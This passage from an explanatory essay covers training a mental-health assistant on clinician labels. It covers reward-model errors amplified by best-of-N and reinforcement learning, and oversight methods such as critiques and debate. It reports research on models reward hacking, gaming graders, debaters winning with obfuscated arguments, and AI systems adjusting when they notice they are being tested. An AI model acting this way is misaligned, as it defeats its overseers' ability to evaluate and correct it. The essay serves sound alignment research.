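In that case the company can refer the question to someone with authority, such as its clinical lead. The lead should decide whether the assistant may ask about the timing of the messages at all, and write the decision down so that it covers every similar reply. Jafari and colleagues object that settling such disputes can create a false consensus and require an expert to abandon a defensible view. But the third clinician can follow the ruling as company policy while still thinking it is wrong, and the company can keep her original label in case the lead reconsiders.

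### Whether to have a single standard

The main argument for a single standard is that the assistant has to send some reply. If its training labels follow two rules, it may learn a mixture that depends on who labelled what. Suppose the clinician who objects to questions about timing labelled most of the replies about divine missions. Users with that delusion would then get stricter treatment for no clinical reason. A single standard also makes errors easier to measure, because a classifier that perfectly followed one clinician's rule would appear wrong whenever another clinician's rule differed. A single standard is probably easier to write down too, since Spangher and colleagues found that stated criteria tended to miss more when more people made each decision.

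However, choosing a single standard also means choosing who bears the risk when experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict disclaimers may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may leave users confused about the assistant's role. They add that patients, carers and community health workers may have different views, so choosing only among psychiatrists leaves these groups out. The best standard may also depend on the service. They suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits its work, whereas with a general chatbot there is no way to know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

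The company's assistant serves a known group of users, so the case for a single standard is stronger than it would be for a general chatbot. The company should still store each clinician's labels separately, record who gave each one and, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, ask the clinicians to state their outlook before they start. It can then train on the standard the lead has chosen, have a person review the kinds of reply that divide the clinicians most, and retrain from the same labels if the standard changes. It should also measure agreement again after each major update, because good agreement on one model's replies may not carry over to another's. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists disagreed much more about boundaries in GPT-5's replies than in Llama 3.2's (0.921 points from the mean, compared with 0.652).

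## What training does with gaps and mistakes

However carefully the company checks its labels, some gaps and mistakes will remain, and the reward model will learn them. They do little harm if the model only scores replies that the assistant was going to send anyway, because if it misjudges 1 reply in 1,000, only that 1 is affected. They do much more harm when the company uses the scores to pick replies or train the assistant, because both processes favour replies that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

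### Picking the best of 1,000

In *best-of-N sampling*, the assistant writes N candidate replies to a message and the company sends the one with the highest score. Suppose 0.1% of candidates are bad but get the top score, perhaps because they mention therapists' diaries, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. If the company picked a candidate at random, it would send a bad reply 0.1% of the time. If it sends the best of N, it sends a bad reply whenever the candidates include at least one of these, which has probability

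1 - (1 - 0.001)ᴺ

| Candidates per message | Bad replies sent | Bad replies sent if the reward model catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

The reward model in the middle column scores 99.9% of candidates correctly however many the assistant writes, so its average accuracy doesn't show the 63% failure rate at 1,000 candidates. A test set of 1,000 random replies would have a 37% chance of containing none of the model's mistakes. Fixing nine in ten of those mistakes would raise accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, but it would cut the failure rate at 1,000 candidates to 9.5%.

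Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, has a similar effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose bad replies score 1, all others score 0, and the original odds of a bad reply are 1 to 999. The best policy multiplies those odds by e^(1/β), so 13% of the assistant's replies are bad when β = 0.2 and 96% are bad when β = 0.1.

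Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from an imperfect reward model grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Weakening this penalty somewhat can therefore turn a rare mistake into the assistant's usual behaviour.

### How a small average error permits a large loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than some better comparison policy. The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards, over replies from the original model.

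The result also depends on how far the comparison policy is from the original one. Its *coverage coefficient*, C, is the average of

(comparison policy's probability of the reply) / (original policy's probability of the reply)

over the replies that the comparison policy sends. C is large if the comparison policy often sends replies that the original rarely sends. Huang and colleagues show that for any method of choosing replies, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there are cases with a regret of at least

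¼ × √(C × ε²)

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is typically off by 0.01, so ε² is 0.0001. If the comparison policy always sends an excellent reply that the original assistant sends 1 time in 10,000, then C is 10,000 and the regret can be at least ¼ × √1 = 0.25, a quarter of the scale. The regret can be this large because an error of a full point on 1 reply in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also says that training can concentrate on the replies where the errors are large and positive.

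The theorem covers the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better. It also assumes that the method can use only the original policy and the reward model, without further labels. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that average squared error is not the right measure, and proves that best-of-N is optimal under a different measure. It still finds that best-of-N can select replies with undeserved scores when N is large.

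### Over-optimisation in experiments

Researchers call this problem *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as a case where the learned reward correlates with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour, but optimising the learned reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the original.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on these labels, optimised a language model against them, and scored the results with the labelling model. At first, scores rose on both the labelling model and the reward models used for optimisation. Then the labelling model's score began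 to fall while the other score kept rising.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the labelling model's score followed these formulas:

- d(a - b × d) for best-of-N
- d(a - b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = a/2b, and beyond twice that distance the results are worse than with no optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

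In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, more labels gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The experiment was designed so that the labels could not be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that mistakes by real labellers would be another source of over-optimisation.

Training directly on people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods such as DPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives to the true reward rising and then falling: it may rise throughout, fall from the start, or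 fall and then rise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of labels lets a developer optimise. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

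√(min(log M, K))

If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The relationship held even when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse.

The formula suggests setting K near the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a message. If the company had 5,000 comparisons and 1% of them were relevant to any one message, K would be about log 50, or 3.9. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N - (N - 1)/N, so this corresponds to picking the best of about 130 replies. That limit may be sensible for average quality, but it can be much too loose for a rare harm. If 0.1% of candidates were bad but got top scores, picking the best of 130 would send a bad reply 12% of the time.

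### Mistakes that do no harm

Some wrong scores hardly affect training, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which ones for *policy-gradient* training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their analysis, training pushes a reply's probability up or down with a force of

(reply's current probability) × (its score - average score)

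For example, suppose the assistant sends an excellent reply 1% of the time, a bland one that only recommends seeing a professional 20% of the time, and poor ones otherwise. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and -1, so the average reward is -0.62. The push towards the excellent reply is 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, and the push towards the bland one is 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28. Training therefore favours the bland reply at first. Once the assistant sends the bland reply nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the excellent reply is rarer than before, so the push towards the excellent reply is small.

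If the clinicians had wrongly scored the bland reply at -1, training would have moved directly towards the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best reply is rare enough at the start. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a related case in which the original model is only twice as likely to give the second-best reply as the best. In that case, the best reply becomes exponentially rarer for a while, even though the average reward rises throughout.

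A wrong score usually does no harm if it is still below the average, because training pushes that reply down anyway, or if the original model almost never gives the reply. The second case is guaranteed only for extremely rare replies and limited training, so it is consistent with the best-of-1,000 example. With typical values in the formula (features of length 1, one unit of training time and the largest possible error), wrong scores are guaranteed to change the final probabilities by no more than 1% only if the replies concerned start out rarer than about 1 in 2 million. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a fault that starts at 1 in 1,000. The longer training goes on, the rarer the replies must be to start with, and this limit tightens exponentially.

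Shang and colleagues used the first kind to design a better test of reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts a mistake whenever the reward model ranks the worse reply higher. Their *harm-aware accuracy* leaves out the mistake if the worse reply still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked which measure better predicted the improvement. Harm-aware accuracy usually did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable replies didn't consistently help.

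The company should measure harm-aware accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy, but it can't rely on either. If it also uses the scores to decide which replies to block, a mistake that is harmless in training, such as a wrong score below the average, could block a good reply. "Harmless" here also means harmless to average reward, which a rare but serious harm barely changes.

The analysis can help in deciding whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, either giving half a point for each or rewarding only replies that followed both. Both ways of scoring tended to work when the instructions were about equally difficult. When one was much easier at the start, giving half points could lead the model to learn only that one, whereas rewarding only replies that followed both could teach it both. Similarly, if the company gave half a point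 for comforting the user and half for not feeding the delusion, the assistant might learn only to comfort.

### Models that learn to game the grader

In these experiments, optimisation reached the reward model's errors through trial and error. Gao and colleagues caution that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

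Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human comparisons, raised this concern in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

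In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said he expects fixes for reward hacking and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. These are one researcher's forecasts, and experiments with small models and simulated labellers can't settle them. The more immediate danger for the company is that the assistant behaves better in conversations that look like tests, so the clinicians' labels no longer describe what users see.

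### Staying close to the original assistant

The simplest remedy is to limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting point, either with a KL penalty or by stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two had much the same effect. Models trained with the penalty moved less far, but they were no better than models trained without it that had moved the same distance.

A KL limit is a weak defence against rare faults because making a rare reply more common needs little KL divergence. To raise the share of bad replies from 0.1% to 10%, the assistant needs a divergence of only

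0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.37

which is less than the divergence from picking the best of three. The limit that Aouad and colleagues' formula suggested for the company was ten times as large. A limit tight enough to prevent this would also prevent most of the improvement the company wants.

Whether a penalty works also depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if such errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can still lead to arbitrarily good policies. If they are more common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the original. Very large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they tested, but they warn that this may not be true of future models.

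The company can get more improvement within a given limit on KL divergence by choosing the right method. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the highest score possible for each amount of divergence, while reinforcement learning and DPO fell well short. But best-of-N requires the assistant to write N replies to every message, which is slow and expensive.

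*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable results. The clinicians judge replies rather than outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their labels. It would be more relevant if the company rewarded the assistant for how calm users later said they felt.

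### Labelling what training produces

The company can also collect new labels as the assistant changes. Selecting replies by score makes the reward model's mistakes easy to find. In the best-of-1,000 example, clinicians who read 100 selected replies would find about 63 bad ones in a little over three hours. To find as many of that kind among randomly chosen replies, they would have to read about 63,000, which would take 2,100 hours. New labels also cover behaviour that first appeared after the first batch of labels, such as the Road Runner agent's trick in the corner of the screen.

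Engineers can look for these replies before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate the result of training by weighting the original model's replies by e^(r/β). The clinicians could then read the most heavily weighted replies first. The estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 replies per message, but needed more when the penalty was weak. The engineers should also pool replies from many messages, since a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies may not appear in the replies to any one message.

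In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of labelling and training, with new labels on the latest policy's replies each time. Over-optimisation tended to shrink, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was most reliable, because a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, but restarting also discards the earlier policy's progress. The experiment used small models, and a separate reward model supplied the labels instead of people, so the right number of rounds for the company may differ.

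The company could use 2,000 of its 5,000 labels for the first reward model and 1,000 in each of three later rounds. It would have to keep the clinicians available between rounds, and each round would delay the next version of the assistant.

### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed training several reward models and combining their scores, so that one model's mistake has less influence. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed why this might help. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order or sample of their training data. The models were almost equally accurate on test data, but two models from separate *pretraining* runs (the initial training on general text) disagreed more than half the time about which of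 16 replies was best.

In a summarisation task, replies chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's replies 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the average score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining, and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining is expensive, and every extra model also has to score every reply.

Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the models share. In a task that rewarded helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the labelled data were lists, so people had not shown a preference for lists. After training against five models combined, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models grows, independent errors cancel, but the policy approaches the one that their shared errors would produce.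 The models would all share any systematic errors in the clinicians' labels.

### Scoring and choosing more cautiously

A *pessimistic* reward model gives a lower score when it has little evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation of the five models' scores from their average, but this usually made little difference. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar replies. Huang and colleagues designed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-N and proved that writing more candidates beyond a certain point does not make its results worse.

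Pessimism penalises replies unlike any that people have labelled, even if they are good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) guarantees a good policy only if the labelled data provide good coverage of the replies such a policy would give. An assistant trained this way on labels about persecution might give vague answers to someone who believes they have a divine mission, because the best replies to that person would be unlike the labelled ones.

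The company can also pick at random from the top tenth of the candidates instead of choosing the single highest score. If 0.1% of candidates are bad but get top scores, they make up 1% of that tenth, so the company sends a bad reply 1% of the time even with 1,000 candidates, compared with 63% if it chooses the highest score. In general, if the company picks at random from a share s of the candidates, no kind of bad reply can become more than 1/s times as common. Redwood's injury filter worked roughly like this. It passed about three quarters of ordinary continuations, so any kind of injury it missed could become only about a third more common. The drawback is that the average reply from the top tenth is worse than the best one. Picking from the top hundredth would recover some of the lost quality but raise the failure rate to 10%.

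## Helping experts judge what they would miss

New labels on the trained model's outputs help only if the clinicians recognise a bad output when they read it. Some outputs are too long or too technical for that, or draw on several specialities. Suppose the company also sells a tool that writes one-page medical summaries, and a psychiatrist is checking its summary of a 400-page record. The summary omits a dangerous drug reaction that appears only in a note on page 212. She would object to the omission as soon as someone showed her the note, but reading the whole record at two minutes a page would take her more than 13 hours.

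An AI system could find the note for her. She would still decide whether the reaction was serious enough to belong in the summary, so the label would record her judgement. If the system instead flagged the summary as unsafe and she accepted this without checking, the label would record the system's assessment. The company hired clinicians because no system had their standard, so it needs to know whose judgement each label records.

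### Critiques

A *critique* is a model-written list of possible faults in an output. After the tool writes its summary, a second model (or another copy of the first) reads the record and the summary and lists what may be wrong, with a page number for each. The psychiatrist opens those pages, decides which faults are real and which matter, and labels the summary.

Researchers call this *rater assistance*. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says their team studies it through fact-checking because people already find that difficult. The answers are also more objective than judgements of quality, so the team can tell whether the help works. This objectivity makes fact-checking an easier case than the clinicians'. A critic can find out whether therapists ask their clients to keep diaries, but the clinician still has to judge whether suggesting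 a diary feeds this user's delusion.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for reviewing default judgments, which a court can issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. Reviewers check the claim against requirements such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. With an AI assistant, their recall improved or held steady on six of the seven requirements, and their precision did so on all seven. They sometimes relied too much on the assistant but still caught most of its mistakes. However, these requirements were already written down, so the results don't show that an assistant can help people apply a tacit rule.

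A critique can also produce the right label for the wrong reason. If the critique mentions only a missing vaccination date and the psychiatrist rejects the summary because of it, her label is correct, but she has still missed the drug reaction. A model trained on that label and her stated reason would learn to include vaccination dates. She should record which fault decided her verdict, and the company should check some of these reasons as well as the labels.

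### Decomposition

*Decomposition* divides a judgement that is too big for one person into smaller ones. A model could split the record into 200 sections and list everything in each that might affect future treatment. Doctors would check the lists, which would then be merged, and the psychiatrist would see whether each remaining item appears in the summary. If the merged list was still too long for one person to check, the company could divide that step as well.

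If doctors and models together handle each section correctly 99% of the time, the chance that they handle all 200 correctly is only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). Some faults are also visible only when someone reads two sections together. For example, a poor kidney test on page 30 and a new prescription on page 310 may each look unremarkable, even though the drug is dangerous for someone with weak kidneys.

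Splitting also removes context, which tacit judgement depends on. A clinician who saw only the sentence "What time do the messages usually come?" could not tell whether it was harmful. The pieces therefore have to be big enough for an expert to recognise the fault in them, and an expert should give the overall verdict rather than have software add up the partial ones.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. One might argue that the summary is safe and the other that it isn't. In each round they write their arguments, then read and answer each other's. After a fixed number of rounds the judge picks a winner, which earns the reward in training. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the debaters would do best by being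 honest. The psychiatrist would only have to settle the point that decided the debate, such as whether page 212 describes an allergy, instead of reading the record.

Debaters can also win dishonestly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes trials at OpenAI in which some human debaters won through ambiguous wording and others through *obfuscated arguments*, whose flaws are very hard to find. One proposed defence against ambiguity is *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. If the opponent had since changed what it meant by a word, the copy's answers would contradict its current argument.

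Tacit judgement is especially vulnerable in debate, because debate takes place in words. If neither debater names the feature of a reply that a clinician is responding to, the debater defending the reply may talk her out of a correct verdict.

### When help adds nothing

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple help lets people judge a system with more knowledge than they have. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban (an invented language). Participants knew the system was usually, but not always, right.

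In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half first read arguments a language model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points GPT-4 suggested checking.

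| Experiment | Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | People before any help | 55% |
| First | GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| First | People who questioned GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| First | People who also read both arguments | 73% |
| Second | GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Second | People who read GPT-4's answer and did research | 74% |
| Second | People who also had the suggested points | 73% |
| Second | Ten people who did research without AI | 73% |

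No group did better on average than someone who always accepted the model's answer. Neither the two arguments nor the suggested points gave an overall advantage.

Confirmation bias was probably one reason. The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. The psychiatrist could make the same mistake if she checked nine facts in the summary, found them all correct, and took this as evidence that nothing was missing. In the second part of the experiment, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

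Bias can't explain everything, because the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer were no more accurate on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, but the group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. The help was also poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. More encouragingly, people in the first experiment who had read both arguments did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

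Earlier results had looked better. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that on factual questions people may have answered when they knew the answer and copied the model otherwise. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions and a person knows the answer to 20% of them, regardless of which ones the model knows. She would then get

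0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%

without evaluating any of the model's arguments. Her advantage would disappear once the model knew everything she did.

The transcripts fit this explanation. People who answered a factual question correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got it wrong sent 5.6, and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. This is only suggestive, because harder questions probably also prompt more messages. The explanation doesn't cover the other task in that experiment, which used questions about stories that nobody had time to read.

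For the company, a clinician's tacit rule is knowledge that the model lacks, so it wants her to overrule the model where she is confident. The company should offer help mainly where she would otherwise be guessing. To measure that help, it should compare her assisted judgements with her unaided ones and with the results of simply copying the model.

### Better results from debate

More elaborate help has done better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Each person chose which of two statements was true. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A comparison group instead questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, a set-up called *consultancy*. Their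 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give. Half of the improvement only brought the group up to that level.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when people voted independently after a debate and the researchers weighted the votes by confidence. Accuracy did not improve further when people discussed the debate and then answered again. If the company uses debate, its clinicians should read it separately and record their verdicts before talking to one another.

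*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped more than consultancy. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In both studies, though, the consultant was a weak comparison. Carro and colleagues had it argue for the true and the false statement in separate runs, so someone who always believed it would be right half the time. Recchia and colleagues' models chose their own answers and were right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which help let human judges do better than they did with a current leading model that chose its own answer, and neither debate study is such an experiment.

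*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a way to train a model. The model solved a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model then judged eight times whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of judgements in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob took part, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge instead of an answer key.

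Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

The judge in this experiment was an AI system, and AI judges don't always benefit from debate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but lowered it from 72.3% to 47.5% when the judge was Gemma-3-4B, a small model. Even a good AI judge would apply its own standard, so the company would still have to find out whether that standard matched the clinicians'.

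### Keeping the expert's own verdict

To see how the help affects labels, the company can have each clinician label an output before she sees any help and again afterwards. If she changes her label, she marks the passage that changed her mind. The help has served its purpose if she changed the label because of a page she hadn't read. If she changed it after reading only the assistant's opinion, the company should go back to her first label and ask another clinician.

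The company can also test directly how much critiques influence the labels. Suppose it takes 100 replies on which two clinicians have repeatedly given the same verdict. For each reply, it shows one clinician a critique giving reasons why the reply is bad, and the other a critique giving reasons why it is acceptable. Random slips alone would make the clinicians disagree on about 8 replies. If they now disagree on 30, the critiques are determining many of the labels.

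Training a model on the labels can also lose some of the expert's judgement. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied the simpler case in which an expert can judge any output but has time for only a few. They trained a small model to grade outputs in the expert's place. Graders trained on the expert's full written assessments were much harder to exploit than graders trained only on scores. In one task, the written assessments gave the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgements.

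In that study, the "expert" was a larger language model that wrote its reasoning before giving a score, so the reasoning could shape the score. But a clinician's explanation may leave out what influenced her label. The company should therefore collect clinicians' comments alongside their labels, but it shouldn't train on the comments in place of the labels.

### Asking specialists what they can rule out

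Sometimes no single expert could give the right answer even with unlimited time. Suppose an AI system reads difficult medical cases and decides whether the heart, lungs, kidneys or nerves are causing the symptoms. A cardiologist may be sure that the heart isn't the cause without knowing what the cause is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure the system's accuracy from answers that only rule out a cause.

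For each case, the company picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the cause lies in their field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option and is called a *complementary label*. The company then counts how often the system's answer is one the specialist ruled out.

Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the share of complementary labels that rule out the system's answer. A correct specialist never rules out a right answer. When the system is wrong, which happens 1 - A of the time, the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the K - 1 wrong options, and the system has chosen one of them. So

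q = (1 - A) / (K - 1)

and therefore

A = 1 - (K - 1)q

If specialists rule out the system's answer in 8% of cases, its accuracy is 1 - 3 × 0.08 = 76%. (Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of q, the other 92%.) The labels give the overall accuracy but don't identify every mistake. In 1,000 cases with complementary labels, 240 of the system's answers would be wrong, and the specialists would identify only 80.

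The formula assumes *uniform sampling*, meaning that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random guarantees this if the specialists are always right. But if only the cardiologist had time to answer, and the system never wrongly attributed a case to the heart, q would be zero and the formula would give an accuracy of 100% however often the system was wrong. Specialists' mistakes would also distort the estimate, which would fall from 76% to about 69% if each specialist wrongly ruled out their own field in 10% of the cases that belonged to it.

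Complementary labels also carry less information than correct answers. To get an equally precise estimate, the company needs

1 + (K - 2) / A

times as many. That is about 3.6 times with four options and 76% accuracy, but about 71 times with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on question sets with known answers. On one set of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On a harder general test, the average estimate was 77% and the true figure was 78%, but estimates from separate runs varied by about 12 points. Combining complementary labels with some correct answers reduced this to less than 2 points. They also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI models, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests.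 The researchers generated the labels from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the experiments tested the statistics but not how reliably a specialist such as a cardiologist can rule out an answer in their own field.

This method preserves tacit judgement well, because each specialist answers within their own field and no assistant influences their answers. But it needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. It could measure how well a system sends patients to the right department. It suits the psychiatrist's summary much less, because a summary can have several faults at once or none.

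### Debate that tolerates some human mistakes

The other methods still rely on people to answer the remaining questions, and people will get some wrong, for example because every labeller falls for the same cue. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that would remain safe if the mistakes were few enough, even if nobody knew which answers were wrong.

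In this version, Alice tries to convince the judge that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Their argument leads to smaller questions, which a person answers. The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that selects at most that share of them. When the debate reaches a selected question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

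Suppose Alice argues that the summary omits nothing dangerous, and her whole case depends on a doctor's view that page 212 describes a harmless rash. Bob can choose that question and reverse the doctor's answer, so Alice loses. She can win only if her argument would survive any set of mistakes within the limit. Irving argues that if Alice and Bob have unlimited ability, she wins exactly when such an argument exists. What happens with real debaters is less clear.

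The unsolved problem is which questions to measure ε on. Doctors might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally answer, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards that 1%. The doctors would then be wrong on most of the questions the debates raised, even though their error rate on normal questions was still 1%. Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters raise, which they can collect by watching debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

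Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on the proposal. The first was that nobody can check ε by experiment when there are no known correct answers to compare with people's. The second was that even correct claims might not survive Bob's changes. Dai imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If ε is a share of all programs, the answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can change all of them. Questions about one patient's record are likewise far less than 1% of all the questions doctors answer, so Bob could reverse every answer about that patient, and Alice would lose even when the summary was perfect.

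Irving replied to the first objection with two suggestions. Developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger, more expert teams more time, then use those answers to estimate how often people are wrong. This requires knowing which questions to sample, which Irving says is hard. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how much caution developers can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong. The reply doesn't address the second objection, which seems to me more serious if ε is measured on ordinary questions.

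The company could try the first suggestion on a small scale by collecting the questions that decided its debates, having a team of specialists answer 200 of them slowly, and comparing their answers with the psychiatrist's. If she was wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but 15% of these, the debates would be leading her towards questions she is more likely to get wrong.

### Mistakes where reviewers are weakest

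Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that mistakes will tend to collect at these weak points. They consider a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even without trying to sabotage the work.

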